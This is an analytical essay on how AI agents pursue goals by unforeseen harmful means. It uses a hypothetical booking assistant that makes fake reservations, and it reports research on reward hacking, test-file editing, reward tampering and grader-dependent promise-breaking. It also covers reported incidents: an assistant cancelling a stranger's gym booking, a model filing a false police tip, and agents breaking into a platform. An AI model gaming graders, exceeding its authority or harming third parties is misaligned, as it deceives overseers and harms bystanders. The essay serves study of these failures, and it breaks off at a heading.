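A designer can check an objective against every plan that comes to mind and still be wrong about what it will lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, calls this problem an *unforeseen maximum* and breaks it into three steps in an article of that name. Let *U* be the score that the system maximises and *V* be what the designer really values.

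1. The designer considers a set of plans and finds that plan *a* has the highest *U*.
2. Plan *a* also has a high *V*, so the designer concludes that a system maximising *U* will do something good.
3. The system searches a larger set, which also contains a plan *b*. *U*(*b*) is higher than *U*(*a*), but *V*(*b*) is much lower than *V*(*a*).

In the worked example with twenty tables, suppose the designer thought of only three plans: the usual table, the early sitting and the private room. The designer scored all three correctly. The early sitting has the highest score, 38, and harms nobody, so the formula looks safe. But the assistant also considers the fake reservations, which score 48. If *V* gives the restaurant's money the same weight as the user's, the early sitting is still worth 38, but the fake reservations are worth −48.

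Yudkowsky's main example comes from a talk that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave in 2009. Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should maximise its gains in compressing sensory data by finding ever shorter descriptions of what it observes. A scientific theory does this by explaining many observations with a few laws, and Schmidhuber expected the goal to lead to science and art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the system would make larger gains by building devices that encrypt a long, regular string of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The string looks random and can't be compressed until the key appears, after which a very short description is enough. The system could repeat this forever without learning anything of interest.

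Schmidhuber had apparently not foreseen this plan, but an audience member thought of it during the same session. A plan that the person making a proposal doesn't foresee may therefore be quite easy for someone else to find.

*Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people sometimes don't look for other plans at all. They notice that a good plan would raise the score and conclude that the system will choose it. But to predict the choice, they would also have to show that no other available plan raises the score further. For example, someone who says that an assistant told to find quiet will pick a quieter restaurant has shown only that this plan would score higher than doing nothing.

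### Plans that become possible after testing

A plan may not appear in testing because the assistant can't yet carry it out. Suppose a developer tests the booking assistant with a single email account, and the restaurant's website accepts one reservation per address. The assistant can't fill the room with fake reservations, so it passes every test. Six months later, another company adds a tool that creates new email addresses to protect users from spam. The model and the booking tool haven't changed, but the assistant can now make the fake reservations. The 30,000 tests in the earlier calculation wouldn't have revealed this behaviour, because the old version couldn't do it.

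*Context disaster* explains the statistical problem by comparing testing to drawing from a barrel. A random sample from one barrel can support a guarantee about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from another. If the barrels are similar, you may still learn something about the second from the first. Yudkowsky notes that this problem has the same form as the unforeseen maximum, except that it involves the plans available during development instead of the plans the designer thought of.

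Schneier and Raghavan argue that this kind of behaviour comes from the model and its harness together, so testing the model alone is not enough. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that agents may combine tools or actions in sequences nobody anticipated. They said this unpredictability makes it hard to assess security risks fully before deployment. They added that agents may behave differently during evaluation, in which case even a test with all the right tools could mislead.

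Still, somebody decides to add each new tool. The company that connects the email tool can ask what the assistant could do with an unlimited supply of email addresses, even if the original developer had no reason to.

### Predicting a more capable planner

Some of this ignorance may be unavoidable. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates why with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't always predict its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident about the result of a game than about any particular move.

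The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. You are equally unsure about either program's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

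A user could sometimes apply this reasoning. Suppose a capable assistant promises a silent dinner at a famously noisy restaurant on Friday at eight. The user might conclude that the assistant knows something about that evening and ask what it is. The assistant's confidence that the room will be quiet is not evidence that it is using fair means.

CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a chapter from an AI safety textbook, applies the argument to current AI systems and concludes that people need alignment methods that work without predicting or checking every action. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting the actions of AI systems is a more fundamental problem for safety than alignment, and that it may be impossible to solve for systems more intelligent than the people making the predictions. Arbital's article explicitly rejects the idea that people can't know anything about a more intelligent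 system. For example, Deep Blue's programmers could know what it was trying to do without knowing which moves it would make.

The argument from superior ability doesn't explain the fake reservations very well, because a ten-year-old could understand the plan and a dishonest rival could have invented it. Another Arbital article, *Cognitive uncontainability*, offers a better explanation, which is that a system less capable than a person overall can still be unpredictable if it searches possibilities that people find hard to explore. In the restaurant case, people can explore these possibilities but rarely bother. This kind of unpredictability is easier to reduce, since a designer can look for such plans without being a better planner than the assistant.

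### What designers could have known

Several people had described this kind of failure before anyone reported a similar real case. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an example of an assistant that hacks a ticketing system to get cinema seats that are already taken. In August 2026, news outlets reported that an assistant had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Schneier wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that he had been using similar hypothetical examples in talks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the case illustrated risks already identified in its guidance, including specification gaming.

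Dragan and colleagues wrote that a user asking for the seats "may not consider" the hacking. As designers, they had considered it themselves, so their example is evidence that a designer can foresee something that surprises the user.

This record is limited evidence of foresight, because researchers describe many possible failures and the ones that later happen attract the most attention. Without counting the others, it is hard to know how good the predictions were. A designer who took the cinema example seriously would also have known only what to look for, not which assistant would do it or whether it would happen once in a thousand requests or once in a billion.

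How much a designer could have foreseen also depends on how precisely one describes the event.

| Prediction | Could a designer have made it? | How useful is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant will sometimes meet a request in a way the user would reject | Yes, from the general argument about incomplete contracts | It justifies caution but doesn't say where to look |
| An assistant that makes bookings will sometimes take or block places that other people want | Yes, by April 2025 at the latest | The designer can test for it on imitation booking sites |
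| The assistant will use eleven false names at this restaurant on Friday | No | It would protect one restaurant for one evening |

The second prediction is the most useful, although getting from the cinema example to the fake reservations takes some imagination, since the reservations involve no break-in. A designer who learned from the example only that assistants might hack ticketing systems would miss the fake reservations, but one who learned that assistants might get what the user wants at other customers' expense would have a good chance of finding them. Listing forbidden routes one at a time has the same weakness as the first designer's narrow lesson.

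A company that says it "could not have known" may therefore be right about the particular route, such as a missing check in a gym's software or a limit on reservations at one restaurant, but wrong about the kind of failure. Since at least April 2025, a company selling a booking assistant has had a published reason to test whether the assistant would take other people's places. If the company never ran such a test, it is partly responsible for not knowing. If it ran a serious test and found nothing, its claim is much stronger, at least until someone gives the assistant a new tool.

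## If the assistant knows what people mean, why would it still do this?

An assistant has to understand people fairly well to fool a restaurant's staff with fake reservations. Such an assistant can surely also work out that the owner and the other diners would object, and that most users would too if they heard why the room was so quiet. It seems strange that it would still go ahead.

Richard Loosemore made a general version of this objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The paper discusses stories in which a future machine has friendly goals but does terrible things. In one, a machine whose goal is to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, while they protest. Loosemore called these stories "logically incoherent" and expected that such a machine would immediately detect the fault in its own design.

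In a later online discussion, Loosemore gave the example of a gardening machine whose planning program concludes that it must pick strawberries with a flamethrower. The machine can predict that the kitchen will receive charcoal, and it can hear the people there protesting. It could go ahead only by treating its planning program as infallible, despite all its other information. Loosemore thought a sensible design would check each plan against very many facts about the situation, and he challenged critics to describe a disaster that such a check would miss.

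The fake reservations might get past this check. The flamethrower fails because burnt strawberries are useless to the person who asked for them, but the fake reservations do produce a quiet dinner. The check would catch them only if it covered other people's objections as well as whether the plan works, and if those objections carried enough weight to change the choice.

### Knowing and being moved

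Yudkowsky, one of the writers Loosemore was criticising, agrees that the machine would understand. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's argument, summarises Yudkowsky as saying that the machine would understand the protests and recognise that its programmers now think its goal is a mistake. According to this summary, it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to do what its programmers want.

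David Hume similarly argued that a belief can't move people to act without some desire. People who know that evolution shaped them to have children still use contraception.

The formula for the twenty-table restaurant can show the difference. Suppose the assistant estimates the chance that the user would object to a plan after hearing how it worked, and the formula subtracts *k* times that chance from the plan's score. Nobody would object to the early sitting, so it still scores 38. The score for the fake reservations depends on the estimate and *k*.

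| Estimated chance that the user would object | Score if *k* = 0 | Score if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 46 |
| 99% | 48 | 28.2 |

When *k* is zero, the assistant makes the fake reservations however well it understands the user, but when *k* is 20, better understanding changes its choice. The assistant therefore needs both an accurate estimate and a reason to act on it, and intelligence provides only the estimate.

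Loosemore replied that the stories assume the designers did their best to make the machine friendly, and that designers who did their best would surely build in such a check. The dispute is then about whether designers can make a system's knowledge of people influence its choices, and keep it that way, which developers of language models have spent years trying to do.

### Models that learn to follow intent

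Yudkowsky's reply is weaker for a language model than for the machines in these stories, because nobody writes a language model's goal as a formula. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes how developers train one of these models. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it on sample requests with the responses they prefer. Finally, a scoring program rates the model's answers, and further training makes the poorly rated ones less likely. The scoring program either learns from human judgements or uses another language model.

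No step in this process gives the model the goal of minimising decibels. It responds to "somewhere quiet" using the same patterns that let it explain what people mean by the phrase, so the gap between understanding a request and acting on it should be smaller. In the table's terms, developers are trying to make *k* large.

Riedl and Desai predicted that an agent with an innocent objective would be "increasingly unlikely" to find and carry out a plan that overtly harmed its user or anyone else. They reasoned that training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at inferring what a request leaves out. Language models already refused to explain how to call in a bomb threat, and Riedl and Desai expected agents to refuse to make the call.

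They allowed for one kind of accident, in which an agent that doesn't understand the consequences of its actions might exceed the authority its user meant to give it. They imagined an agent sent to buy groceries just after a bird flu outbreak. The agent has to decide whether eggs are still worth buying at a much higher price.

The fake reservations fall between the bomb threat and the eggs, since the plan is plainly harmful but each booking looks ordinary. Riedl and Desai say that alignment training has so far focused on harms such as defamation and instructions for making bombs. A model could learn to refuse all of those without learning to keep track of how many tables it has booked. The prediction also depends on what other training the model receives.

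### Training that pays for results

Many developers now also use *outcome-based training*, a form of reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) that rewards a model for the result it reaches, with little or no check on how it got there. It works roughly as follows.

1. The model receives a task with a result that a program can check, such as repairing some code so that it passes its tests.
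2. The model makes many attempts, which differ partly by chance.
3. An automatic grader scores the result of each attempt.
4. The training program adjusts the model to make the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose a developer trains a booking assistant this way on simulated restaurants. The grader awards one point if the dining room is quiet and zero otherwise. Honest plans succeed 60% of the time, and fake reservations succeed 90% of the time. At first, the model tries fake reservations in 2% of its attempts. If each round of training adjusts the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward, the share of fake reservations rises to 3% after one round, 54% after ten and over 98% after twenty.

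The numbers are invented and real training algorithms are more complicated, but the model doesn't have to forget anything about restaurants for this to happen. After training, it could still explain why fake reservations are wrong. The growth depends on the 2%, so if earlier alignment training had stopped the model from ever trying the plan, the grader would have had no attempts at it to reward.

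Developers have seen similar behaviour in programming tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding problems and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files, and Redwood used them to study the behaviour. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems also routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only for the test cases or playing down problems in their work.

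### Two ways to learn the wrong thing

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two sources of this behaviour. In *specification gaming*, the reward or the training examples are flawed and favour something the designer doesn't want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training examples but leads to bad results in new situations.

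In the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, a program was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. During training, this was indistinguishable from looking for the coin. The reward was correct, unlike the one in the boat race, where the program earned more points by circling.

A booking assistant could go wrong in either way. If the simulated restaurants include other customers but the grader doesn't take them into account, the assistant gets more reward by blocking their tables, which is specification gaming. If the developer forgets to simulate other customers, every table the assistant doesn't need stays empty, so it has no use for fake reservations and never makes any. "Find a quiet room" and "find a quiet room without pushing anyone out" then get the same reward, and the assistant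 may learn either goal. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the assistant starts work in a real city, where other people want tables too.

The developer can deal with specification gaming by correcting the grader. With goal misgeneralisation, the grader has made no mistakes, so the developer instead needs to add training situations in which the two goals lead to different actions.

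The goal a system learns may depend on what stands out during training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise. If every booking task includes a noise reading and none mentions other diners, the noise reading would probably stand out more.

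Training that rewards minor gaming can also lead a model to more serious gaming. The DeepMind paper discusses *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although no earlier task had trained it to do so. Because the researchers designed the series to encourage gaming, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

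### Aiming at the grader

The model in that experiment may have learned something more general than a list of tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *reward-seeking* for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer intends, reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts just like one that follows the developer's intentions.

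The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how far the difference in their style matched the difference in what they had been taught about the grader.

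The documents had to name someone who disagreed with the grader. If they had said only that the grader likes a certain style, a model that wanted to help users might have adopted that style because it assumed users liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions favored the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little.

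The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found it couldn't finish the task without it. In one condition, the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
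|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less often when it believed the opposite. A booking assistant with the same tendency would leave the other tables alone in a test that seemed to check for false names, but might book them in a test that seemed to measure only the noise level.

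The late version had broken its promise at about that 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't create the dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, nearly removed it. The gap between the two conditions is therefore better evidence of reward-seeking than the 87% alone.

To check their method, the researchers trained three models, each to favour a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models, but on the other three sets of tasks it showed the user-favouring model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood had trained on coding problems. After that training, the average shift towards the grader for one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model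 and from 2 to 15 points in the other.

The evidence for a rise during training still comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the copies in ways the researchers didn't measure. Because the run left out safety training, the results are better evidence of what outcome-based training does by itself than of how the assistants that companies sell behave.

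### Why varied training might encourage it

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, on why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures behind these changes as measurable quantities, and they checked it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

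Training on many kinds of task might teach a model to work out what the grader rewards. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, which is plenty to learn a separate trick for every kind. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only ten attempts at each. A trick that works on one kind of task then has at most ten chances to earn a reward, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in any of the 10,000 attempts.

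An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

Developers usually correct goal misgeneralisation by adding varied situations to training. If the prediction is right, this won't discourage the habit and may strengthen it, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses the grader's standards will score well in the new situations too.

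The o3 results don't test this prediction directly, because Højmark and colleagues compared versions that differed in how much training they had, not in how varied it was. Reward-seeking could also spread without causing more harm to third parties. If the grader reliably penalised fake reservations, a reward-seeking assistant would avoid them as long as it expected a grader to notice.

### Does alignment training hold?

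Alignment training might still prevent all this by making the model unwilling to try harmful plans. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later rewards conflict with that training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, in three stages to follow a short constitution. Its rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

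The constitution training slowed the rise in harmful answers to such requests but didn't prevent it. In 60 steps, the rate rose from 8% to 82% without the training and reached 60% with it. By step 120, the two kinds of model were about level. When the researchers kept rewarding models for following the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still reached 65%.

The models with a constitution also reasoned that the rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without one. The paper takes its title from a model that decided a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". A booking assistant could similarly reason that no one loses anything because reservations are free to cancel.

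The constitution also had an uneven effect on cheating. Before the researchers rewarded any rule-breaking, the models that had learned it gamed simple written tasks less often than the original model, but cheated about as often on one set of longer programming tasks. This fits a suggestion in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (Yudkowsky, 2026) that the part of an AI system that talks agreeably to users isn't in charge of the part that does the work. Yudkowsky bases this on personal observation of two recent models, and compares the talking part to Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The comparison goes well beyond what Khursheed and colleagues measured, but both the essay and their results give reason to doubt that a model's good answers about ethics will carry over to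 its actions.

This evidence weakens the reasoning behind Riedl and Desai's prediction more than the prediction itself. They expected harmful plans to become rarer as models got better at inferring what people want. But the late version of o3 could recall that leadership wanted honesty and still break its promise, so better inference isn't enough to prevent such behavior. The prediction could still come true if developers stop harmful shortcuts from earning rewards. Even if harmful plans are "unlikely", they can still happen, as when an assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

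Progress isn't guaranteed either. Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 the testing organisation METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Outcome-based training can reward both cheating on a test and harming a restaurant, though the two are different.

### Three diagnoses of a fake booking

Suppose a developer learns that its assistant has fully booked a restaurant under invented names. The assistant may have misread the request, failed to notice the harm, or noticed it and gone ahead. The reservations would look the same in each case, so to find out which happened, the developer needs to recreate the task on a mock booking site and change one thing at a time.

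| Diagnosis | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the request | The assistant took "quiet" to mean an empty room | It stops when the user explains that a low murmur is fine |
| Failed to notice the harm | The assistant treated the other tables as spare | It stops when it learns that the restaurant will turn people away, even if it believes nobody is checking |
| Noticed and went ahead | The assistant expected the harm, but the harm had too little effect on its choice | It continues after learning of the harm, or stops only when it believes somebody is checking |

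A clever system can fail to notice a problem because a model can have a fact available and not use it, although Loosemore's objection makes this sound impossible. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models could reliably state the invented preferences when asked directly, but often failed to use them while writing code. An assistant might likewise answer questions about the ethics of fake reservations perfectly and never raise the subject while filling in a booking form.

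The developer would have to repeat each version of the task many times. An assistant that rarely makes fake reservations might make none in a few runs, so it could seem to have stopped even if the change had no effect.

The original records may also help show whether the assistant noticed the harm. If it wrote that the restaurant would lose money and then blocked the tables, it had noticed. If it wrote nothing about the restaurant, the developer can conclude much less, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. For example, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the model never mentioned one.

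The false names are another clue. If the booking site accepts only one reservation per person, the assistant may have changed names just to get the form to work. But if the site would have accepted twelve tables under one name, the assistant most likely invented eleven more because it expected the staff to object.

Motivated reasoning makes it harder to tell whether an assistant failed to notice the harm or noticed it and went ahead. An assistant that writes "these tables are free, so nobody is harmed" may have made an honest mistake or found a convenient argument. The developer could show the same plan to a fresh copy of the model and present it as the work of another company's assistant. If the copy usually recognises the harm there but argues that there is none when doing the task itself, an honest mistake is less likely.

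A warning about the harm can also mislead the developer. An assistant that stops after reading one may be responding to the harm, or it may have taken the warning as a sign that a grader is checking. To test which, the developer could use the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies of the assistant on different sets of invented documents. Both sets would say that fake reservations hurt restaurants, but the first would add that graders penalise them, and the second that graders measure only the noise level. If only the second copy makes fake reservations, the assistant knew about the harm but was responding to the grader.

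## Has a real assistant done this?

In the closest reported case, an assistant booking gym classes for an Australian man told him in April 2026 that it had removed a stranger from a waiting list, which moved him up one place. ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, published the story on 10 August. ABC called the user Andrew, and later reports identified him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at Affinda, a company that sells AI products to other businesses.

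### The gym booking

Bird's assistant ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to websites, calendars and email. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Bird gave the assistant instructions over WhatsApp. He had already used it to manage his email and book restaurants, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report.

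Bird wanted places in classes that filled up quickly. The assistant found that the gym's software accepted reservations months further ahead than the rules allowed. It booked him into classes that way and told him what it had done.

Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. It answered that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place to test what it could do, and that Bird was now third.

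Bird told the assistant to undo this, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software checked for permission when somebody made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when somebody cancelled. The assistant could therefore take away a stranger's place but not give it back. The stranger could rejoin only at the back of the list.

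Bird then asked the assistant to report the flaw to the company that supplies the booking software. The assistant drafted an email and Bird approved it, but nobody appears to have told the stranger.

### How good is the evidence?

Almost everything known about the case comes from Bird and from messages his assistant sent him. ABC published some of these messages, which are better evidence than Bird's memory, but they show only what the assistant wrote, and a language model can describe an action it never carried out. The gym's records could show whether the assistant did what it described, but ABC didn't name the gym or the software company, and the company told ABC it doesn't discuss specific security matters.

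Bird's first account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, was also less dramatic. He wrote that the assistant could cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waiting list, but not that it had done so. He didn't mention his question about the waiting list or the failed attempt to undo the change. He later deleted the post without explaining why and declined a BBC interview. One commenter on an online forum noted that the post was gone and had lacked some of ABC's details, and another wondered whether the incident had happened at all.

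The difference may be because Bird preferred not to say on his employer's website that his assistant had removed a stranger from a list, or because the story grew between April and August. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his post argues that businesses should give agents generous permissions despite the risk. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quoted the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion, whose writer took his claims "with a huge grain of salt". But someone inventing a story to advertise AI agents would probably have included its most striking detail in the post.

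Dozens of news outlets repeated the story within a day, adding opinions but little evidence. The AI Incident Database lists only two reports under *Incident 1642*, Bird's post and ABC's article, and says the assistant "reportedly" removed another member. The software flaw is somewhat better supported than the removal because it appears in both of Bird's accounts, while the removal appears only in the second.

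The published accounts also disagree about the order of events. The Next Web says the assistant removed the stranger before Bird asked about the waiting list, and Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* says it had "already" done so. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts Bird's question first. The ABC passage Schneier quotes fits either order. If the removal came first, Bird was already third on the list when he asked, but didn't know it.

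### Whose failure was it?

The order matters because some people blame Bird. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked to move to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. According to the BBC, the assistant had also told Bird earlier that it had got around the limit on advance bookings, so he was asking an assistant that he knew would break the gym's rules.

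This argument fails if the assistant removed the stranger before Bird asked. Even if it acted afterwards, Bird had only asked whether something was possible. A gym member who asks a receptionist, "Is there any way I could move up the list?" expects to hear "no", or perhaps that people often drop out on the day. The member would be surprised if the receptionist removed somebody from it.

Some readers commenting on Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* suspected that the booking software's developers had enforced the rules on the page customers see but not on the server. One of them thought this made the developers responsible, since the assistant had only sent requests that the server accepted. Another reader replied that it is usually a crime to walk into an unlocked building with "keep out" signs.

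Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure", because Bird asked for a booking and the assistant exploited a flaw and removed another user. Shafiabady also criticised the software and thought fragile systems of this kind were the real risk. Andrew Kay, of the security company Illumio, blamed a combination of the user's goal, the assistant's autonomy and the missing check.

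A working permission check would have prevented this removal whatever Bird asked and whatever the assistant was inclined to do, so the software flaw is the easiest of the three causes to fix. Fixing it wouldn't help in the quiet-restaurant example, where the assistant doesn't need such a flaw. The restaurant's user doesn't ask to jump a queue either. The only cause the two cases share is the assistant's willingness to use a stranger's place.

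Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any similar software could have done the same, and that the latest models from leading laboratories would usually refuse. If so, the case partly reflects the particular model used at the time. But models that usually refuse could still carry out many removals if enough people use these assistants.

### The Australian government's account

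The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, called the case specification gaming (ASD, 2026). It wrote that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. It also listed factors beyond the model itself that make such behaviour more likely, including ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and software flaws.

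The label fits the gym case better than the restaurant case, because Bird objected as soon as he learned what the assistant had done, while the restaurant user has no complaint. ASD slightly overstates the result when it writes that the removal achieved the task, since Bird had asked about first place and got third.

The agency's verdict doesn't make the facts any more certain. It cites ABC's report and mentions no investigation of its own.

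### Comparison with the restaurant

| | Quiet restaurant | Gym waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A quiet room | A higher place on the list |
| Means | Reservations under false names | Cancelling a stranger's reservation |
| Victim | The restaurant and the diners it turns away | The person who was first on the list |
| What the user knew | Nothing, before or after | That the assistant had broken the booking rules, and later that it had removed somebody |
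| Reversibility | The assistant could release the tables until Friday evening | The assistant couldn't restore the place |

If the assistant removed the stranger to move Bird up the list, the harm was a means to that goal, because Bird would have been fourth again if the gym had noticed and put the stranger back. But the assistant's message describes the removal as a test, and the test would have been just as informative if the gym had restored the stranger's place a minute later. On that description, the stranger's loss was a side effect. The assistant could have avoided it if Bird had a second account, or a friend at the gym willing to lose a reservation for the test.

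The assistant's choice of victim was odd. Removing any one of the three people ahead of Bird would have moved him up one place, but the assistant picked the person at the front, who would have been the first to get in if somebody dropped out. An assistant that gave even a little weight to other people's interests would have picked the person in third place, or asked Bird first.

The assistant mentioned "other people's reservations" in its message, so it clearly knew that the reservation belonged to somebody else, and a simple misunderstanding is unlikely. When Bird asked it to undo the change, it explained that the stranger would have to go to the back of the list, but the messages don't show whether it had considered what the stranger would lose before it acted. A rerun of the task on a mock booking site could help settle the question, but nobody has published one.

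The gym case is in some ways closer to Dragan's example of a model that hacks a fully booked restaurant and replaces a guest's name with the user's. In both, the user wants something that other people already hold, and the assistant gets it through a flaw in the software. The classes that Bird's assistant booked months ahead are more like the fake reservations. Each booking took a place before other members were allowed to try for it, and none of them would have known why the class was full. But Bird's bookings were in his own name, and he presumably meant to use them.

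Bird's assistant also told him what it had done, so he could object, try to reverse it and report the flaw. The user in the restaurant example isn't told, and the owner would probably blame a prankster or a competitor. Cases like the gym's are therefore more likely to become public than cases like the restaurant's.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

Companies that build the models can read their own records, so they can find cases that no user would notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour that the company had found in Claude:

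- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said most of the behaviour was a form of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Bird's assistant fits this description if it removed the stranger after Bird asked to move up. The waiting list was the restriction, and an assistant that stopped would have told him to wait.

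The best-documented case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to come up with example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

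The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police department learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The department said in a statement that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

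The false tip is somewhat like the fake reservations, since the assistant invented a witness much as the restaurant assistant would invent diners. But any harm from the tip would have been a side effect. The task was to do something typical with a web page, and the model would have completed it just as well if the police had discarded the tip without reading it.

"Persistence" doesn't explain this case very well either, because the model didn't face any obstacle. A form for reporting information about a murder suggests an obvious example task, and the instructions, at least as Anthropic summarised them, didn't tell the model to avoid forms that real people read. An employee with the same instructions would probably have skipped the page or stopped before pressing "submit". The tip did little damage because it was labelled as spam, not because the model was cautious. If it had reached a detective,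 the police might have spent time looking for a person who didn't exist, or found a real person who happened to match the tip.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported on 30 July and 9 September. The Philadelphia police records support this for the false tip. Outsiders can't check the claim for most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering these cases, but it has an interest in calling them minor.

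In a far larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that independent researchers found that hundreds of agents took part, and that OpenAI called their behaviour "unexpected".

### Which outsiders lost something?

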